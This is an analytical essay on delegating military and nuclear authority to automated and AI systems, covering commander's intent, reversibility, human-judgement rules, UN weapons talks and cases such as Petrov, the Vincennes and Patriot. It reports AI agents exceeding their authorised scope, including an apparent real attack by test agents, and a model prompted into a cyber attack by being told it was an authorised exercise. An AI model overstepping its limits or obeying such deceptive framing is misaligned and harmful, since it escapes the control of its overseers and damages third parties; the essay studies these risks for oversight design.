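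Delegating authority in advance depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Suppose a colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge so that a retreating brigade can cross. If the brigade crosses elsewhere, a captain who knows the purpose can leave, but one told only to "hold the bridge" may lose soldiers defending it needlessly. Australian doctrine calls acting on the commander's purpose in this way "disciplined initiative" and treats it as a duty.

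A captain's mistake at a bridge will rarely start a war. Eisenhower's commanders could have started one, so he gave them strict triggers as well as an explanation of his purpose. Taken together, these cases suggest six conditions for sound delegation:

1. The giver is competent, meaning that they hold the authority they are giving and understand what the delegate will do with it.
2. The giver states the scope of the authority and the events that trigger it.
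3. The authority expires, as Eisenhower's did when a commander regained contact with the president.
4. The giver can recall it, and can stop an act already under way where that is physically possible.
5. The delegate reports back to someone able to correct or punish misuse.
6. The delegate grasps the giver's intent well enough to recognise when following the instructions would defeat it.

The historical cases met these conditions unevenly. For example, each use of Eisenhower's authority was temporary, but the arrangement outlived his presidency. Blair believed that versions of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s. A government that wants an emergency measure to stay temporary should make the measure itself lapse unless a leader renews it.

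### A machine as the delegate

A president can question a general who holds delegated authority, but a machine is harder to understand because much of its behaviour depends on training data and thresholds that engineers chose. Eisenhower insisted on approving any supplementary guidance to his commanders. The equivalent for a warning system would be approving the threshold at which it classifies a radar track as an attack. An update may also change the system's behaviour after a leader has approved it. Hegseth's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release would therefore be a poor fit for any system with authority to use force, unless each new version needed fresh approval.

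Machines can be very good at staying within a stated scope if engineers can express the limits in numbers and enforce them physically. A missile battery that cannot fire outside one sector of sky will stay within that limit, whereas a human officer might exceed a similar limit out of panic or ambition. But nobody can define a "major assault" as precisely as a sector of sky. AI agents are also harder to confine than a conventional missile battery because they take instructions in ordinary language and choose their own steps.

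In 2026 even leading developers had trouble keeping such agents within their limits. OpenAI acknowledged in an August incident report that agents it was testing had probably carried out a real attack on another company in July. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases did not involve military systems and do not show how often a military agent would exceed its orders, but they are good evidence that telling an agent its limits is not enough to keep it within them.

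An enemy can also deceive an agent about what it is authorised to do. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli describes a cyber attack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had convinced an AI model that it was conducting an authorised defensive exercise. Eisenhower's warning about "misinformation" applies to this case. Oktenli recommends a mechanism outside the model that blocks any action without valid permission. This is sensible, but he points out that checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up from many permissible steps.

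Expiry is easier to arrange than recall. A timer can withdraw a machine's permission at midnight, whatever the machine is doing. Recall is less certain because the order must arrive in time and the enemy may jam it. Oktenli proposes that systems pause before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives. This works well for an attack that can wait, but in a defensive system it lets the enemy disarm the defender by cutting communications. Perimeter poses the opposite danger, because losing contact with the leadership helps to meet its conditions for launch.

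A machine can report back by recording every step it takes, but a commander cannot read millions of entries and will probably rely on software to summarise them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares this with China's Tang dynasty, whose emperors used palace eunuchs to speed military orders past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first.

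Niu also finds that AI failures are less publicly visible in countries with more capable and digitised governments, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Those governments may hide failures or fix more of them early, and Niu does not claim that the data show which. For a military delegate, the practical lesson is to keep the original records and have people check some of them without using the system's own summary.

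A human delegate can also refuse an order. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on prisoners. Software has no such duty and faces no punishment. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, but someone can remove that training or, as in the 2025 attack, write prompts that get the model to comply, so a commander cannot rely on it to refuse unlawful orders. Replacing a crew with software therefore removes the chance that someone will refuse to commit a crime, unless another person who can refuse has to approve the act.

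Copies of the same software have the same flaws. Suppose 100 air-defence batteries detect a stray weather balloon. If each battery has its own crew, with an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking the balloon for an attack, the chance that at least one will fire is about 63 per cent, and the chance that ten or more will fire is less than one in a million. If identical software controls every battery and has the same 1 per cent chance of error, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will fire; otherwise none will.

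Suppose a hundred weapons are controlled either by separate crews, each with an independent 1% chance of firing by mistake, or by shared software with a 1% chance of firing them all by mistake. The average number of mistaken shots is one in both cases. The shared software is safer if a single shot would start a war, because it is less likely to fire any, but much more dangerous if a neighbour would forgive one shot and not a hundred. Real crews share training and rumours, so their mistakes are not fully independent either. An enemy who discovers the software's flaw could trigger it everywhere at once, although engineers could also correct it everywhere.

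### Can software follow a commander's intent?

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. They think "meaningful human control", a common standard for autonomous weapons, keeps people too closely involved in each action. Constant supervision removes much of the speed that makes autonomy useful, and it fails when the enemy cuts the radio link. Under their alternative, "meaningful human command", a commander would state an intent and the machine would act on its own initiative within it.

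The opposing view is that nobody can delegate intent to software. A good subordinate knows what the commander would want in a situation that neither of them foresaw, including when to abandon the order. On this view, software has only the objective it was given. In the bridge example, it would keep defending the bridge even after doing so no longer served any purpose.

Current language models can restate a commander's purpose and often infer parts that the commander left unsaid. It is harder to know whether a system will act on that purpose when its sensors fail or an enemy feeds it false information. A colonel has some basis for trusting a captain after months of exercises together, and the captain has to live with the consequences of a mistake.

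Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this. Drawing on earlier work, they assess whether machines can meet each principle of mission command. They answer "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. For competence and risk acceptance they answer "yes", reasoning that machines can quantify a risk and choose a course of action. But if a machine calculates a 2 per cent risk of hitting an airliner, a person with the authority to accept that risk still has to decide whether to take it.

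Their proposal makes most sense for limited tasks, such as letting a drone that loses its radio link keep searching a valley until its fuel runs low. For a strategic decision, a commander who sets tight limits is back to ordinary pre-delegation, with its triggers and exceptions, while one who sets broad limits relies on the machine for understanding and initiative that Hepworth and colleagues are unsure it has. Until someone can show that a system handles unforeseen cases well, a government should choose tight limits, even though they make the system less useful.

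### Delegating only reversible acts

One simple way to set those limits is to let machines take only reversible actions on their own. Oktenli proposes a version of this rule in his Modern War Institute article. A system might collect more data or change position by itself, but it would need a person's explicit approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm. The Cipher Brief makes a related case for delegating more in cyber defence, where failure means a compromised network rather than a destroyed building.

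The rule is attractive because it leaves people able to correct a machine's mistakes. It is hard to apply when an action is technically reversible but its consequences are not. For example, a jammer can switch off after ten minutes and leave a satellite undamaged. But if that satellite detects missile launches, its owner may mistake the lost signal for the start of a nuclear attack and, before the signal returns, launch missiles that it cannot recall.

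Jamming a television satellite for ten minutes would be far less dangerous, even with the same equipment. The danger depends on whether someone can undo the act before it causes permanent harm, and that depends partly on how other governments interpret it. An automatic system would need to know which satellite it was jamming and what else that satellite did. Some satellites serve both ordinary military communications and nuclear command, so this may not be clear even to an expert.

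A reversible step can also make an irreversible one easier. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing Perimeter's preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because the command launched nothing. But the command prepared the system to transmit a launch order and gave a reserve post conditional authority to issue one. A government that let software take such preparatory steps because each was reversible could end up one decision away from war without any leader having chosen to get that close.

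The rule is too strict in other cases. Destroying an unmanned drone that has entered a closed military range is irreversible, but the loss may be small. Shooting down an incoming warhead is irreversible, but so is letting it land. Eisenhower's test was how much damage an act would do and where. He gave commanders the most freedom in air defence, where they could fire nuclear weapons at bombers, because he thought using them on military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter".

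Reversibility therefore works best as a default rule. A machine may act alone if people will notice a mistake and can undo it before it does lasting harm. A government that wants an exception for an irreversible act should have to show that waiting would also cause irreversible harm, and that physical limits confine what the machine can hit. A short-range interceptor defending a ship might qualify, but a system that jams missile-warning satellites should not, even if an operator can switch it off quickly.

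## What human judgement means and what the rules require of it

Requiring a person to approve irreversible acts does little good if that person approves them without real scrutiny. According to press reports that Amoroso and colleagues cite, one of the anonymous sources on Israel's target selection said the 20-second check was meant to confirm that the marked person was male. If the account is accurate, the officer could approve or reject each strike, but checking the person's sex could not catch the software's most dangerous mistake, which was marking a civilian man as a fighter.

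### What judgement adds to approval

Judgement is the thinking that ought to come before an act of approval, such as pressing a key or signing an order. Suppose software recommends sinking a freighter because it has identified missiles on board, bound for an enemy. An admiral could approve the strike in a second, but judging it would require understanding more than the cargo, for instance that the freighter belongs to a neutral country hosting ceasefire talks.

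The admiral would then have to weigh outcomes that have no common measure. Sinking the ship keeps missiles from the enemy, but it kills the crew, may end the talks and may bring the neutral country into the war. Better sensors would help the admiral predict these effects, but not decide how much each one matters.

The admiral should also doubt the data. Two reports of missiles are little better evidence than one if both come from the same informant, and yesterday's photograph cannot show whether the crew unloaded the cargo overnight. Software may do some of this checking faster than any staff could, if its designers foresaw the problem.

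Finally, the admiral must be able to reject the software's recommendations in practice as well as on paper. Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive against refusing. An officer who overrides the software and turns out to be wrong takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. A low refusal rate by itself doesn't prove that officers are reluctant to refuse, because the recommendations may be good. A commander could test for reluctance by slipping bad recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the staff reject.

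### "Appropriate levels" in American policy

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for every use of force. It also leaves open where and how people should exercise their judgement.

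The word "appropriate" is sensible because a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone that targets people. But the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, so in practice the directive constrains the department mostly through its review procedure.

Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they ask whether the system will keep to the time and area the commander intended, and whether it will stop or consult an operator if it cannot. The deputy secretary can waive most of these requirements when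 the military need is urgent.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected need no senior review. Automatic defences of crewed ships and bases against missiles are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would not obviously qualify, because they would defend a continent rather than a ship or a base. The directive is about weapons, so software that only gives advice, like the admiral's, would probably not need review at all. Because the directive is departmental policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

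### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which can sound like a demand for a person at the trigger. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the phrase a different meaning and set two conditions for it.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Both conditions adapt an older theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an act if it came from a process in them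 that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

Suppose an air-defence battery fires at anything flying towards a city above a certain speed, and its commander wants to stop attackers without killing travellers. If the battery fires at a fast civilian jet, it has failed to track the commander's reasons, even if an officer was sitting beside a cancel button. A battery that recognised the jet's civilian signal and did not fire would do better on tracking, even with nobody at the console. It might still fail on tracing, for example if the engineers did not know where the army would put it and the officers did not know which signals it relied on, because each group would then understand only part of the danger.

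Hepworth and colleagues' objection that meaningful human control keeps people too close to each action is therefore weak against this version of it. Testing for tracking is a bigger problem. Engineers can check whether a battery spares airliners in 1,000 simulated flights, but a government's reasons for going to war or holding back may change after one telephone call from the other government, and a system cannot respond to reasons that nobody has given it.

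Most writers have applied the standard to autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision-support systems, which are designed to let users accept, revise or reject their output. They argue that short deadlines, opaque software and the limits of human attention can lead users to approve the output without properly assessing it. They want the person to act as a fail-safe, catching mistakes that a machine would make but a person would not, so they propose software designed around its users, a clear division of responsibility within the command, and training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. Governments would write these measures into a treaty or, failing that, into their own doctrine and manuals.

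The extension to decision support is right in principle, because most of the AI now near strategic decisions is of that kind. It is harder to say when a government has done enough. Commanders who set their own tempo, as in Gaza, can give reviewers more time. In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time leaves a person only a few minutes, so the measures would have to make those minutes more useful, and it is unclear how far training can do that.

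### The text the UN experts adopted

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026, their group of experts adopted by consensus a set of "elements of an instrument" that could become the basis for new rules.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system is broad. It covers weapons and other components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Sari thinks the loose phrase "operating together" could cover sensors and analytical software that feed data to an autonomous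 weapon. It would not cover software that advises a person who then fires.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained how he understood the definition, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. In his reading, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The definition also distinguishes between targets that people have picked themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system picks. On that reading, a battery told to fire at four bombers on an officer's screen could fall outside the definition, but one told to fire at "fast aircraft" would fall inside it.

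The requirement for human judgement is in paragraph 36, and its wording shifted during the talks. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last session Turkey's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", and the chair used the same words when he presented the report a week later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged delegates to link "human" to both nouns in her statement to that session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Without that link, a government could argue that a timer or a boundary in the software supplies the control, and that a person's judgement is needed only in the background.

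Docherty listed four measures in the draft of paragraph 36:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the system, so that a person could assess whether its use met legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Commanders would restrict the scale, duration, area, types of target and number of engagements.
- Only a human could change the system's targets and mission parameters.
- People could deactivate or neutralise the system.

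Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the states that insisted on changes to the draft. Delegates removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair's summary is more favourable, saying that the text still includes safeguards for various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects. That requirement would preserve part of the tracing condition, but the cuts weaken the demand for a design that makes such understanding possible.

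Delegates also narrowed the text from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which does not cover the decision to go to war. A system could therefore satisfy all the elements and still start a war that its government had no right to start.

The governments also do not agree that the words "control and human judgment" require anything new. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not mean constant direct control. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that human control was important, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

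### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the treaty's five-yearly Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted governments to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, a demand set out before the conference in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A majority of the treaty's members supported them. In September, 76 states had backed negotiations, and halfway through the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

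The conference works by consensus, however, so a majority was not enough. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Early on Saturday 21 November it gave the expert group two more years. The group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, the Turkish news outlet Anews reports.

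Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. Austria, which wanted a treaty, had warned that another mandate for discussion would not resolve any of the open questions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remained possible.

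The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews, and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution from October in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The ICRC also wants stronger rules than those the experts adopted. Its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would leave less to judge at the moment of firing, because a warship stays a military target, while a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

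Supporters of a treaty may now try the General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. A treaty negotiated there could include most countries but not the United States and Russia. Those two countries will still largely set their own rules on human judgement, at least until 2028.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks cover conventional weapons. For nuclear weapons, there are only political promises to keep humans involved, and their wording differs. The American promise, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement was narrower, affirming human control over the decision but not mentioning the information behind it. Russia joined neither the 2022 joint statement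 nor the 2024 agreement.

The American promise is better because it also covers the warning that informs a president. But it does not specify how much time the person in the loop should have, what they must understand, or whether they need any evidence besides the machine's. As Amoroso and colleagues note, nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations for them or select responses. A president could therefore keep the promise and still only endorse a machine's conclusion, as Erskine and Miller feared.

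A nuclear decision involves questions that cannot be answered from sensor data. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but left open whether using them would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split evenly, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. Software might estimate how many warheads are coming, but the enemy's intentions and what would be left to save also help determine whether the country's survival is at stake and whether a nuclear response is necessary and proportionate.

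The promises also do not cover decisions that come before the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a conventional war, an automated system could jam a warning satellite or sink a submarine without anyone breaking the promises, and a president might then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis that a machine had made worse.

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode looks like a clear breach of the American promise. A defender of their plan could reply that the president made the decision in peacetime, by recording a response to each kind of attack, and that the machine only carried it out. That reply works only if judgement months in advance can replace judgement at the time of the attack.

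### Early or late judgement

Santoro thinks the last moment is the worst time to rely on a person. In his main example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers then see one. They consider how it is moving, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue.

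Any policy on firing at vans must also balance the risk of letting attackers through against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants leaders to decide that balance beforehand, through doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of the system. Operators would watch for signs that the system was going wrong, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, but would not second-guess individual shots.

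He argues persuasively that whether a civilian lives should not depend on which soldier is on duty, and that people who answer to the public should decide how much risk to accept. His factual assumption that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses" is weaker. A soldier who met the van's driver yesterday, or can telephone the next checkpoint, has more. Engineers might eventually connect the system to the checkpoint too, but until they do, removing the soldier's judgement also means losing this extra information.

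Santoro answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable to model by asking why a tired person would do better in a situation too new for a well-trained model. The person may be no better at identifying a van, but may notice that something is odd, hold fire and ask for help. Engineers can also design a model to stop when it is unsure and hand the case to a human. Those are the model's hardest cases, and the human needs enough time and information to judge them.

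His proposal for monitoring also fits some systems much better than others. An operator can spot drift in a system that attacks vans every day, but a system for answering a nuclear attack might act only once, so nobody could find a pattern in time to correct it.

Those who defend late judgement can also argue that circumstances change what an order means. A president who decides in January how to answer an attack cannot know that the enemy's government will fall in March, or that a new enemy commander will be trying to stop the war. Advance instructions can include exceptions only for events that somebody imagined.

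### A ship's automatic gun

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships at close range, is a good test of both positions. When the crew sets it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. An officer who had to approve the shot would have only the radar track the gun already uses, and no time to learn anything else. Santoro is right about this decision, and the American exemption for ship defences makes sense for the same reason.

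But good design was not enough to prevent two incidents involving the Phalanx gun. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet for several minutes, but the Phalanx was on standby. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the frigate Jarrett was near the battleship Missouri with its Phalanx on automatic. The gun fired at a cloud of chaff, metallic strips the Missouri had released to confuse the missile, and some of the rounds hit the battleship.

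In both cases the important decision was which mode to use. The Stark's officers had to judge whether a jet from a country not at war with the United States might attack, and the Jarrett's officers had to consider what a nearby friendly ship would do when a missile came. Engineers could have helped, perhaps by stopping the gun from firing towards a friendly ship, but they could not have known years earlier which ships would be near each other that night.

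The right mode also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the gun's software recognises 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless objects for missiles. In a battle where one approaching object in ten is a missile, about 92 per cent of the software's alarms will be correct. In a quiet strait where only one object in 10,000 is a missile, about 1 per cent of them will be correct. The designers therefore cannot decide in advance, for every voyage, whether the gun should fire by itself. Someone on board, or at a headquarters that knows the region, has to keep making that decision.

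For weapons that must act within seconds, then, a government should focus on the design, the standing rules and the choice of mode, and should not count a cancel button as human judgement. The same applies to an orbital interceptor as to the gun, although choosing its mode would be far harder because a mistake could destroy another country's rocket. After a nuclear warning, a president has minutes, during which a second type of sensor or a call to the other capital may supply facts that the software lacks. If enough weapons would survive a first strike, the president can wait longer. A president can prepare by recording preferences in peacetime, but should still decide how to respond at the time.

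## How well people judge under time pressure

Leaving the final decision to a president at the time of an attack helps only if people judge well in the few minutes they have. The record is mixed. In 1983 a Soviet officer doubted a missile warning that turned out to be false. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread correct data and shot down an airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American missile crews trusted a system that had mistaken friendly jets for enemy missiles.

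### Petrov and other false alarms

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The Soviet authorities published no inquiry, so the story comes largely from interviews Petrov gave after the Cold War, and the timings are approximate.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and a screen reported that the United States had launched a missile. Over the next few minutes, the system reported four more launches. About five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov told his superiors that it was false. He then had to wait roughly another 15 minutes, until Soviet radars would have been able to detect any missiles. The radars detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

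Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Americans open to retaliation. He also distrusted the warning system, which he thought had gone into service too early. Neither reason was proof, and he later said he had been only about half sure. He was comparing the warning with his own idea of an attack, which could have been wrong, since the Americans might have fired a few missiles first to kill the Soviet leadership.

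He had no authority to launch anything. His report went to senior commanders who might have doubted the warning themselves, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

American officers could check two other false alarms more easily. In November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers looked at the raw reports from satellites and radars, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes, though fighters had already taken off. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused displays to show a changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no missiles.

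In both American cases the fault lay between the sensors and the screen, so checking the sensors exposed it. In Petrov's case the sensor itself was at fault. He needed a different kind of sensor to expose the error, which meant waiting until half of a real missile's flight time had passed.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded on tape what its radar detected and which buttons the crew pressed. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the tapes and testimony to reconstruct the seven-minute flight.

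| Time (GMT) | Recorded position of the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian transponder code | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | Check the airline timetable; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 6:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Send the first radio warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Report a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
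| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell the regional commander they will fire at 20 miles; one officer says it may be an airliner |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; warnings continue |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, still climbing | Begin reporting, late in the minute, that it is descending |
| 6:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fire two missiles, which hit it at 13,500 feet |

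About 290 people were on board, and all of them died.

The crew made two mistakes about the aircraft. One concerned its transponder, which answers a radio query with a code. As the airliner took off, the sailor who supervised identification aimed his query device at the area around the runway, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its reply to the ship. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so the sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

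The other mistake came in the last half-minute before the captain fired, when the sailor who coordinated tactical information called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made new data fit that belief. The inquiry also considered the simpler possibility that he called out the falling range and others mistook it for altitude, or that he confused the two himself.

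The officer advising the captain on air defence had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but didn't look at it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he had found reliable. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps only because they had heard it over the same internal circuit. One remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

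Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats, the jammed gun and a turn so sharp that books fell off the desks. Checking the altitude would have taken one glance at a console, so lack of attention was a bigger problem for him and his adviser than lack of time. The displays added to the problem because the large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude, and the consoles showed it as a number without indicating whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

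Eighteen miles away, the captain of the frigate Sides had the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was not a threat. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, was not coming close to his ship and was emitting no fighter radar. His task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards him. Even so, his assessment shows that the available data could support the right answer.

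The inquiry found no negligence, but also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending had mattered. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, since a fighter could also have attacked from 13,000 feet.

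A military has reasons to be lenient when it judges its own officers, and Crowe did not acknowledge until 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters. But the tapes are good evidence of what the crew could have read on their consoles.

Before the shooting, Aegis supplied a height, a speed and a transponder code, and the crew had to work out what they meant. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the shooting as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but the inquiry does not support this.

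### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system of ground-based radars and missiles that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004.

The battery's software compared the jet's flight path with its stored criteria and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The supposed missile appeared to be coming straight at the crew, who queried its transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the jet's two airmen.

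The board found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with more practice at recognising generic threats than at spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

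On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of an American Navy F/A-18, which the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the two accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in the automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the error worse.

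The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did try to check the machine's identification of it as a missile. They queried its transponder, but neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder would have replied. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar mistake when they took unanswered radio warnings as a sign of hostility, since the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb to be listening to the distress frequency. Petrov's radars gave a much better test, because real missiles would have had to appear on them.

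The risk of doubting a warning also differed. Petrov could report a false alarm without adding to the danger he was already in. A real anti-radiation missile might have killed the Patriot crew within a minute if they had held fire. Rogers had in mind the attack on the frigate Stark the year before, when its crew had waited too long.

### Two experiments

Case studies give a distorted picture of how often people fail, because governments investigate disasters but seldom record operators' correct decisions. Experiments can count both failures and successes. Researchers have used them to look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it.

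Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only some of the aircraft's features. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and varied whether respondents heard that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

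Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. In the researchers' model, among those advised by AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group was most likely to change its answer because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

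That may be right, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Someone who changes a quarter of their answers may be too trusting or may be sensibly taking good advice. Respondents averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The 16 per cent figure is also an estimate for the very top of the scale, which few respondents came near.

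They also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background were right about half the time when they changed an answer on AI advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. More knowledge of AI seems to have helped them judge when to accept the advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

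| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
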